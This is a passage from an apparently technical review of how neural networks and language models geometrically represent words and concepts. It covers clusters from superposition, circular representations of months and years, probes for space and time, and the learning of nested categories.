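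Projection also needs smaller weights. To recover a word by filtering out interference, the network needs a signal close to 1, and so a vector with a length of about 1. The squared lengths of all the words' vectors then add up to about $d$. Under projection, they add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of $P$, which is exactly $m$. For the six words, the totals are about 6 for filtering and 2 for projection. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, they are about 10,000 and 200. **Weight decay**, a common training method that keeps weights small, therefore favours projection.

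This comparison leaves out accuracy. The covariance of real text has only approximately low rank, so a projection loses whatever lies outside its $m$ patterns. Whether that loss matters depends on the data. Elhage and colleagues had also tried features correlated in pairs, but Prieto and colleagues point out that all the principal components of that data carried substantial variance. A projection would have placed the two members of each pair at the same point. On real text, a network can use projection for the shared patterns and the ReLU to remove some of the remaining errors.

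### Clusters in bag-of-words models

To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each example was a bag of words, recording only which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input to $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct it, on about 1.6 million examples.

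At $m=200$, the word vectors formed the clusters mentioned earlier, including verbs, proper names and sports words. Words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups within a larger science cluster. At $m=800$ the clusters had faded, but weight decay brought them back, as the argument about weight size predicts. That argument isn't needed to explain the clusters at $m=200$, which appeared without weight decay. With 50 words per dimension, there is probably too much interference to filter, and a dimension is more useful if it stores a pattern that many words share.

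A smaller experiment, with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, shows the change from one method to the other more clearly. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in that circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the older toy models. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

The evidence for the word clusters is mostly visual. The team projected the vectors onto a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours together, and coloured the words by categories that a language model had proposed and the team had corrected by hand. Two other projection methods gave similar pictures, but projections like these can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

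The reconstructions are more direct evidence that interference helps. Prieto and colleagues scored them with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Reconstructions of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames scored above 0.5 on new texts, but close to zero when the input contained only that one word. For 81 per cent of the new texts that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU also helped by suppressing "Beatles" in texts that had the related words but not the name.

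The same network can use different methods for different words. At $m=800$, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that level. The remaining words, about 5,400, presumably fell below it with or without the ReLU.

The results also depend on the length of the texts. When the team combined more lines into each example, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and the reconstructions became closer to linear. The main experiments used a long window of twenty lines, which favours clustering by topic. A language model's task is also different from reconstruction. The team found similar clusters in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared in the text, which is still a form of reconstruction.

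### Which words can come next

Next-token prediction can produce another kind of cluster, made up of words that can fill the same gap in a sentence, such as *cup* and *mug*. Grouping these words directly helps the model predict the next word, even if they rarely occur together.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, analysed what happens when a large enough model trains until its loss is almost as low as the data allow. They found that the directions of its vectors depend mainly on which words ever follow each context, and hardly on how often they do. This is because the model gives every word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with an exponential function, which never returns zero. To bring the probability of a word that never follows a context closer to zero, training has to keep pushing its logit further below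 the others. The logits of two words that do follow the context only need to differ by a fixed amount, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Consider a vocabulary of *pepper*, *vinegar* and *flour*, and two contexts that *flour* never follows. After context A, *pepper* comes next 90 per cent of the time and *vinegar* 10 per cent. After context B, each comes next half the time. If the logits in each context average to zero, they are

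$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:}\quad & R\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23\right) + (1.1,\,-1.1,\,0),\\ \text{B:}\quad & R\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23\right), \end{aligned}$$

where $R$ is the part that grows during training. The cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is 0.84 at $R=3$ and 0.98 at $R=10$. The different frequencies are still there, but they account for less and less of the total.

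Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for context vectors in a simplified model, where training can set the vector of every context freely. If the same set of words can follow two contexts, the contexts' vectors end up pointing in the same direction. The model still predicts the correct frequencies, because it stores them at right angles to the part of the vectors that grows. To estimate the whole arrangement quickly, the team takes a table with a 1 wherever a word follows a context and a 0 elsewhere, and subtracts the average of each context's column. In this estimate, two contexts are closer the more possible next words they share, and two words are closer the more contexts they can both follow.

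The team tested this on short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained a four-layer transformer on a dataset with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The similarities among its vectors closely matched the predictions. The vectors for the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" pointed in nearly the same direction, and those for the verbs *go*, *eat* and *sing* were close to each other. On 100 complete stories, a 12-layer transformer also followed the rough estimate.

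Current language models don't meet the conditions of the proof. It requires at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 small has far fewer. It also requires a very low loss. In the small example, the probability of *flour* after context B is only about 1 in 44,000 at $R=10$, and real models don't assign such low probabilities to every word that never follows a context in training. Most long contexts also occur only once in a corpus, so the table records a single next word for them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, answer that a model also trains on every shorter opening of a text, and many of these have several possible continuations.

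Zhao and Thrampoulidis built such tables for 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories and from Wikipedia text. The individual directions they extracted were hard to interpret, but words with the same signs along the five to seven strongest directions often belonged together. The groups included past-tense verbs and proper names in the stories, and months and numbers in the Wikipedia text. Contexts such as "want to" and "love to" had the same signs as the verbs that can follow them. Sorting GPT-2's word vectors by sign also gave recognisable groups, but the team didn't have the full table for GPT-2's training data, so this result doesn't test whether the table explains the groups.

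The theory fits the earlier finding that the embeddings of Pythia and OLMo reflect similarity more than relatedness. Shared topics help predict the next word, so they must still affect language models. The bag-of-words experiments don't measure how much the resulting clusters matter compared with those formed by grammar and substitution.

### Communities in human learning

*Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation* describes an experiment by Schapiro and colleagues (2013) that tested whether people learn communities from sequences alone. Participants watched a random walk over a graph of 15 abstract images. The researchers assigned the images to the nodes at random, so participants could not infer the communities from the images' appearance. Participants came to treat transitions between communities as boundaries between events, although every possible transition was equally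 likely.

Such a graph can have three communities of five nodes. In each community, all the nodes are neighbours except one pair, and each member of that pair has a neighbour in another community instead. Every node then has four neighbours, so each possible next image has a probability of one in four, whether it lies inside the community or outside. But two images in the same community share two or three of their four possible successors, while images in different communities share at most one. By Zhao and colleagues' estimate, a next-token model trained on this walk should therefore also group the images by community. Schapiro and colleagues trained a simple network that did group them this way. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, a model of connected neurons learned connections that reflected the communities of a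 similar graph.

According to the review *Network architectures supporting learnability*, Karuza and colleagues later had participants judge whether each image was upright or rotated, which gave a reaction time for every transition. People's expectations depended on both the graph and the route through it. Routes that crossed every edge once or visited every node once had different effects from a random walk. Kahn, Szymula and colleagues found that the structure of the network behind a sequence affects how strongly the brain represents it (*Network structure influences the strength of learned neural representations*, 2025).

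Brain recordings give mixed evidence that objects from the same community are represented more similarly. *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape* compared brain responses to objects from the same community and from different ones, correcting for the similarity of signals recorded close together in time, which could otherwise look like a community effect. In 14 brain regions, objects from different communities were easier to tell apart than objects from the same community, as expected, but in 13 other regions the reverse was true. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reported a clearer result from recordings of single neurons in patients. The neurons' activity came to resemble the graph underlying a sequence of images, and the resemblance lasted after the sequence had ended.

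These results make it plausible that a language model could learn communities without any difference in transition probabilities, but they don't show that it does so for the same reason as people. Fifteen images are unlikely to exceed the capacity of human memory, so the experiments provide little evidence about clustering caused by limited capacity. They are closer to the theory that items cluster because they share successors, which doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. In some regions, members of a community became easier to tell apart, so prediction doesn't always make related items more alike.

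### The cost of clustering

The three sea words shared one dimension without errors only because they always occurred together. If a text contains *harbour* and *tide* but not *salt*, the network computes $2/3$ for all three words, so it wrongly adds *salt*, and its output doesn't show which word is missing. If only *harbour* occurs, all three get $1/3$. Adding a constant of $-1/3$ would remove the two false positives, but it would also remove *harbour*, and when all three words occur, it would lower their values from 1 to $2/3$.

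Prieto and colleagues found the same trade-off in their autoencoders. "Christmas" had a reconstruction value of only 0.2 when it was the sole word in the input, and it got closer to 1 when the input also had words such as "December". The network couldn't reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in contexts without other weather terms. Reconstruction is therefore worst for words in unusual contexts, even though they may be most informative there.

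Even words that the network could barely reconstruct, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, formed clusters by meaning. The network had learned which words they tend to occur with, but little about when each one occurs. A clear cluster of chemical terms on a plot is therefore no evidence that a model can tell those terms apart.

A model with enough dimensions may confuse the members of a cluster only temporarily. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained an image classifier on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. At step 55 it had separated the two common digits from each other and from the rare ones, but it still confused the rare ones with each other. By step 60 it made no errors. This order matches their theory, in which the difference between the rare digits is the weakest pattern in the data. They expect a model with fewer dimensions than patterns to keep the strongest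 patterns, and a small test with a squared-error loss supported this. Such a model might never learn some distinctions within a cluster.

Overlap can also produce false associations between features in different layers. If two features overlap, a connection meant for one also affects the other. Olah and colleagues call these unintended connections interference weights and mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail. When the researchers trained two copies of a toy model from different random starting points, only the useful connections matched, so comparing copies can help separate them from the unintended ones. But the features in that test were uncorrelated. If the data lead every copy to form the same clusters, two words from one community may overlap in every copy, and the comparison could miss a false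 association between them.

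## Cycles, timelines and maps

March comes between February and April, and Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille. The words in a community need not have an order like this, and nothing in the six-word example distinguishes *harbour* from *tide*. Language models represent much of this kind of order where it exists, and for the months of the year, a short calculation from word counts gives the shape of the vectors.

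Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news headlines through the open Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name. On the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of new places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The $R^2$ was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and only 0.36 for the locations of points of interest in New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

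A probe can predict the positions of places accurately even if the model has no map. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's position from its training labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For places in the missing country, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put them in roughly the right direction from the other places, but at the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), so the evidence for a timeline is stronger than the evidence for a map.

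In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, and grouped the features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 small, one group arranged the days of the week in a ring, another did the same for the months, and a third placed the years of the twentieth century in order along a curve. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had rings for days and months.

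### From translation symmetry to waves

Karkada and colleagues trace these shapes to a regularity in the text. How much more or less often than chance two months co-occur depends mostly on the time between them, so January and February have about the same entry in $M^\star$ as November and December. This is **translation symmetry**, which means that moving both words by the same number of months leaves the entry unchanged. The 12-by-12 block of $M^\star$ for the months then follows from seven values of a function $C$, called the kernel. These are $C(0)$ to $C(6)$, one for each possible distance around the year.

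Since word embeddings follow the eigenvectors of $M^\star$, the next step is to find the eigenvectors of such a block. Number the months $j = 1, \dots, 12$ and give each the value $\cos(\theta j)$. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all the months. The two months at distance $d$ from month $j$, one earlier and one later, contribute

$$C(d)\big[\cos\theta(j-d)+\cos\theta(j+d)\big] = 2\,C(d)\cos(\theta d)\,\cos(\theta j).$$

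This is the original value, $\cos(\theta j)$, times a factor that is the same for every month. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, provided that it fits into the year a whole number of times, so that December joins up with January. That requires $\theta = 2\pi n/12$ for a whole number $n$, and the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_n = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n d}{12} + C(6)\cos(\pi n).$$

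A sine wave with the same $n$ has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs (except at $n=6$, where the sine is zero for every month). The constant wave, $n=0$, disappears when principal component analysis subtracts the mean. Up to a common factor, the coordinates of month $j$ are then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \dots\Big).$$

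These are Fourier coordinates, each a wave of a fixed frequency. The first pair places the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The second pair circles twice a year, so January and July have the same position in it. Adding one coordinate of the second pair as a third axis bends the first circle up and down twice, into a saddle shape. Other researchers had called such bends "ripples", and here they are the higher harmonics of the same kernel.

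How flat the circle looks depends on how fast the eigenvalues shrink. Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel for months falls off roughly exponentially. Let the year run from $-1$ to $1$, and let $\sigma$ be the distance over which the exponential drops by a factor of $e$. (The full kernel adds up the exponential over repeated trips around the year, because "January" near "April" can mean this January or the next.) With many evenly spaced items, the variance along each wave of pair $n$ is proportional to

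$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$, which is half a year, $a_1^2$ is 0.184 and $a_2^2$ is 0.049, so the first pair of waves carries about 3.7 times the variance of the second. The exact formula for twelve items gives 3.5. The ratio can't exceed 4, however slowly the kernel falls. If each month co-occurred above chance only with itself, the ratio would approach 1 and no circle would stand out.

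*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the month result on text8, a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample. The average entry at each distance explained 87 per cent of the variation among month pairs. The median step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 in the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. Both teams calculated their word vectors from $M^\star$ instead of training them, so these comparisons test the symmetry of the text and rely on the earlier theorem for the link to training.

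Storan and colleagues also extended the argument to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two major or minor chords occur together stays roughly the same when both chords are transposed, or when inversion swaps major and minor. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the vectors closely matched this prediction.

### Years and places

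A timeline has ends. The year 1700 has no earlier neighbours in a set that starts there, so the two contributions that combined so neatly for months are no longer both present. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential kernel. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't come in pairs, and their frequencies aren't whole multiples of one another. For positions $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ they alternate between

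$$\sin(kx)\ \text{ with }\ \tan k = -\sigma k, \qquad \cos(kx)-\frac{\sin k}{k}\ \text{ with }\ \tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2},$$

and the variance along each is again $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. At $\sigma=1$ the lowest frequencies are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91. The slowest wave runs from one end of the timeline to the other, turning back slightly near the ends, while the next one separates the middle from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe.

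The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they break the symmetry. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports preliminary evidence of another departure. In GPT-2 small, twentieth-century years seem to lie further apart the more recent they are, as on a logarithmic scale, which evenly spaced years would not produce.

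If the coordinates are waves, a probe that predicts the year has to build a straight line out of them. Its best approximation is the Fourier series of $x$, cut off after the waves the vectors contain. In the periodic case with many items, the $n$-th sine wave accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the line's variance, so one wave accounts for 61 per cent, two for 76 per cent and ten for 94 per cent. The remaining squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. On a map the error shrinks more slowly, because there are many more ways to place a wave on a plane. Halving it takes about four times as many components, compared with twice as many on a cycle.

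The error on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at about the predicted rate. Extra components help only while the probe has enough training examples, as the earlier test with too many components showed, although penalising large probe weights avoids the worst of that problem. The theory also fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that, as they gave their probes more of the top principal components, the order of the predictions improved much faster than the predicted coordinates. In the theory, slow waves provide the order and fast waves add precision. (The first several components mainly separated different types of entity, which the theory doesn't cover.) A probe can therefore recover latitude even if no single direction in the model represents it.

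Places are unevenly spaced, which makes them harder to treat exactly. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, and they looked similar in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This is weaker evidence than the month result, because they chose the exponential's two parameters by eye and compared the patterns visually. In Gemma, they had to leave out the strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

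Some of what a probe finds may come from country names. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that probes can also recover coordinates from static word vectors such as GloVe's, and that removing the directions spanned by country names worsens the probes' performance more than removing those spanned by comparable random words. The similarity of a place name to many ordinary words also correlates with the place's coordinates, at up to 0.45. These results support an explanation based on word statistics, but they don't show how much of the geography comes from distance and how much from borders.

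### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how months co-occur with each other, so it does not depend only on that information. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. In the experiment, they instead edited the counts, setting $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$ for every pair of months so that all 144 entries in the month block of $M^\star$ became 0. Deleting the sentences would also have removed the other word pairs in them, so the edit isolates the effect of the month pairs better but changes the corpus less.

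They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The team excluded "May" when finding the plane, because of its other meaning.) The dot products between months came close to the entries that the team had erased. A model with 25,000 dimensions could have reproduced the zeros exactly, but 1,000 dimensions are too few for that, so the model has to keep the patterns that many words share, including the seasons.

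"Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a **latent variable**, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in the counts. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has its own peak time $t_i$, and at time $t$ its probability is

$$P(i\mid t) = P_i\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big],$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

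$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big],$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over all times $u$. Co-occurrence then depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. Translation symmetry, which the first part of the theory had to assume, follows from this model, and it covers every seasonal word and not just the twelve months.

The model also explains why the circle is robust. As with the 300-word communities earlier, the eigenvalue of a shared pattern grows with the number of words that share it. The entries of $M^\star$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, so setting a 12-by-12 block to zero can't move any eigenvalue by more than $12\times2=24$, however large the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the gaps between the main eigenvalues are far larger than 24, so the eigenvectors hardly change.

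To see how few words are enough to recover the order of the months, the team factorised a small matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month block set to zero. The months came out in the right order, but they didn't when the team used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words. The team had picked the seasonal words using the months' embeddings and the known order of the calendar, which makes their success less surprising. But the error also fell, more slowly, as the team added words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Much of the vocabulary seems to carry a little information about the season.

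### Circles in language models

Gemma 2 2B was never trained on $M^\star$, but its activations for months and years look much like the predicted curves. They also show effects that the theory leaves out. For example, Gemma processes a year one digit at a time, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations.

Researchers have since found the same kinds of structure in other models. An earlier team had described activations for stars and other celestial objects as lying on a sphere, and Storan and colleagues reanalysed them. In five of the seven models they examined, the largest of which had 123 billion parameters, the main patterns were spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signals of time and place in current embedding models, using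 only the vectors that the models return.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles to calculate, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 125, but GPT-2, which also has the circle, got only 10. In the two larger models, they moved the activation for the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle does affect these answers.

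*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding six and eight to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It computes the sum using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the 12-month circle. The two findings are compatible if the circle identifies the starting month and a general-purpose adder does the rest.

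The space between the points on a ring may also mean little. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous ring of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

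*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had found that the weekday ring closely matches the pattern of the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues found that answers change smoothly along the ring only when they move the activation close to the output. When they did so in an early layer, the later behaviour changed in steps, with seven stable regions, one for each day. The word statistics behind the Fourier theory fix positions for the seven day names, and the theory doesn't require the model to use the positions in between. (A concept that really is continuous, such as colour, might behave differently.)

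Even for word vectors, the theory makes simplifications that matter. It assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, which isn't true of the Wikipedia matrix. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their predictions usually miss the overall size of the waves, although the frequencies and relative sizes fit well. The exact formulas also require evenly spaced items. Principal component analysis can produce waves from many kinds of smoothly varying data, so a wave-like plot alone is weak support for the theory. The deletion test and the predicted amplitudes are stronger evidence.

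The theory's main gap for language models is still that it uses only pair counts, so it can't explain how a transformer uses the rest of the prompt to move its representation of "May" back onto the circle.

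## Hierarchies and nested categories

Categories can be nested: a canary is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Neural networks often learn the larger categories first. In 2004, Rogers and McClelland described a network that learned to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its internal vectors first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order using a simpler network whose entire training they could calculate.

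### Two birds and two fish

The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. It receives an item as a one-hot vector $x$, computes a hidden vector $W_1x$, and predicts the item's properties as $W_2W_1x$. A single layer could make the same predictions but would learn them in a different order.

Take a canary, a robin, a salmon and a trout. All four move, the birds fly, the fish swim, and each animal has one property of its own, such as the canary's yellow colour. The table of properties, $\Sigma$, has one column per animal, with a 1 for each property the animal has and a 0 for each one it lacks:

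| Property | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red breast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink flesh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown spots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues used a table of this form for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Singular value decomposition, which extends the eigenvector calculation to tables that aren't symmetric, writes $\Sigma$ as a sum of modes. Each mode combines a pattern over the animals, a pattern over the properties and a singular value $s$, which is the mode's strength. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^\top\Sigma$, whose entries count the properties each pair of animals shares. An animal shares 3 properties with itself, 2 with the other member of its group and 1 with each member of the other group.

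Let $c$ and $d$ be the strength of one mode in the first and second layer, so that the predictions contain the mode with strength $a = cd$. If the weights start small and training is slow, gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s-cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s-cd),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Small starting weights also keep $c$ and $d$ nearly equal, and then

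$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a).$$

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the equation for the modes of word2vec. A mode that starts at $a_0$ is half learned at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. For $a_0 = 0.001$, the four animals give these times:

| Pattern over canary, robin, salmon, trout | Strength $s$ | Half learned at |
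|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$: what all four share | 2.65 | $1.5\,\tau$ |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$: birds against fish | 1.73 | $2.2\,\tau$ |
| $(1,-1,0,0)$: canary against robin | 1 | $3.5\,\tau$ |
| $(0,0,1,-1)$: salmon against trout | 1 | $3.5\,\tau$ |

In a single-layer network, the equation is $\tau\,db/dt = s-b$, so every mode that starts at zero is half learned at $0.7\,\tau$, whatever its strength. The order in which modes are learned therefore comes from having two layers, because each layer's gradient is scaled by the strength that the mode already has in the other.

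The hidden vectors reflect the tree's structure. An animal's coordinate along a mode is $\sqrt{a}$ times its entry in the pattern (scaled to length 1), so all four animals start close together, while $a$ is small. At time $2.65\,\tau$, the squared distance is about 0.3 between the two birds and 1.6 between a bird and a fish. By the end of training these distances are 2 and 2.7, so the split between birds and fish is clearest partway through training.

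Some predictions get worse before they get better. The shared mode and the bird mode both raise the predicted yellowness of the robin, because robins resemble canaries. The prediction climbs to about 0.38, and only the canary–robin mode brings it back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. However, the total error over all animals and properties never rises during training.

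### When broad distinctions come first

Suppose an animal has similarity $p$ with itself, $q$ with the other member of its group and $r$ with each member of the other group. The squared strengths are then $p+q-2r$ for the broad split and $p-q$ for each fine split, so the broad split is stronger exactly when $q>r$, that is, when two birds have more in common than a bird and a fish.

For larger trees, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by a process modelled on evolution. Each property starts at the root as $+1$ or $-1$ and flips with a small probability on every branch. If each group splits into many smaller ones, the time to learn a level is proportional to $\sqrt{M/\Delta}$, where $M$ is the number of groups at that level and $\Delta$ is the similarity that items gain by sharing a group there. If every split has the same number of branches, $M$ grows exponentially with depth, so deeper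 levels take longer to learn.

A model can learn an intermediate level of a hierarchy first if the groups at that level contrast strongly. If birds tend to lack whatever fish have, the similarity between the two groups is negative, which weakens the mode for "animal" and strengthens the one that separates birds from fish. The team suggests this may be why people often name things at a middle level, as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

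A narrow category may also be too weak to learn at all. Consider $K_o$ items among $N_o$, with $K_f$ properties among $N_f$ that occur in those items with probability $p$ and elsewhere with probability $q$. The network can detect the category only if its coherence,

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

exceeds 1. When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties passes this threshold among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a coherence of 1.26. One with 30 of each doesn't.

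These results require a linear network, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. With large starting weights, two networks can learn to make the same predictions but arrange the items differently. A language model is nonlinear and its inputs are correlated, so the calculation is at best a guide to its training.

### Taxonomies in word statistics

Word2vec receives no list of properties, but the words that occur near "canary" and "robin" can play a similar role. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies this idea to WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". The theory assumes that $M^\star_{ij}$ is positive and depends only on the number of links between two words, $D$, falling as $D$ grows. In Wikipedia, its average is roughly

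$$M^\star \approx 1.97\,e^{-1.235\,D},$$

so every extra link reduces it to about 29 per cent of its previous value.

This tree has words at every level, unlike the four-animal table. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are at the bottom. Exchanging the plant branch with the animal branch leaves all distances unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each either stays the same or changes sign under the exchange, and the same argument applies to every smaller branch. Some eigenvectors depend only on how general a word is. Each of the others has opposite values for corresponding words on the two sides of one split and is zero outside it.

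With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.5, for a pattern in which all seven words have the same sign. The contrast between plant words and animal words has an eigenvalue of 2.7. The two finer contrasts, "flower" against "tree" and "bird" against "fish", each have an eigenvalue of 1.8. "Bird" and "fish" therefore share a coordinate for being animals and differ along a weaker direction.

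The paper proves that a taller branch's leading contrast is always at least as strong as a shorter one's. This is because the smaller branch's matrix of contrasts is a corner of the larger one's, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. Combined with the earlier learning-time equation, this result predicts that a word2vec-like model learns to separate broad categories before narrower ones.

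To test the geometry, the team sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word. They compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of word vectors factorised from $M^\star$ and with the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an older relative of the Gemma 2 2B model used in the month experiments. A language model has one output vector for each token, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's logit. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better before the team shuffled the words than after, even when the shuffling was only within each tree.

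The match was much weaker for activations in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B. That test used a single word as the prompt, so it doesn't show what happens to the hierarchy when the word appears in a sentence. As in the month experiments, the team calculated the word vectors directly from $M^\star$, so the word-vector result mainly supports the assumption about distance. Since they examined only finished language models, they didn't test whether Gemma learned the broad categories first.

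### Right angles between broad and narrow concepts

A geometric account by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues, published in 2025, starts from what a model should be able to do with its vectors. Changing a representation from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. They therefore expect the vector for a narrow concept to equal the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it:

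$$\ell_{\text{bird}} = \ell_{\text{animal}} + \delta, \qquad \delta\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}} = 0.$$

Here $\ell$ stands for a concept and is estimated from the vectors of many words in the category. In Gemma's output vectors, these angles are close to 90 degrees. But *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports nearly the same angles in artificial vectors calculated only from the fitted distance formula. Replacing each broader concept with a random one moved the angles well away from 90 degrees in both sets of vectors.

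A simplified calculation shows why this test can't decide between the explanations. Let $B$ and $F$ be the average vectors of the birds and the fish, and suppose the concept vectors are plain averages, with equal numbers of each kind of animal. Then $\ell_{\text{animal}} = (B+F)/2$ and $\delta = (B-F)/2$, so

$$\delta\cdot\ell_{\text{animal}} = \tfrac14\left(\|B\|^2-\|F\|^2\right).$$

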